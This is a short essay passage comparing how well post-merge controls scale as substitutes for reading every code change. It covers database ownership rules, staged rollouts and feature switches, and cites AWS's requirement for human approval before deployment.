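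Controls after the merge scale better than reading every line, but some scale better than others. The shop writes an ownership rule once for each table, and the rule then applies to the next 10,000 changes without needing anyone's further attention. Service permissions and delayed deletion work the same way. Staged rollouts need machines, traffic and well-chosen metrics, but little work per change. Feature switches and proofs need new work for most changes, though an agent can do some of it. For a small shop with too little traffic for a useful canary, the database rules are probably the best place to start.

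Google and Amazon built their staged rollouts on top of review, so their experience doesn't prove that review is now dispensable or show how well the rollouts would work alone. AWS requires a team member to approve every change before the pipeline will deploy it, and Liguori calls that review a critical step because it is the last time a person looks at the code.
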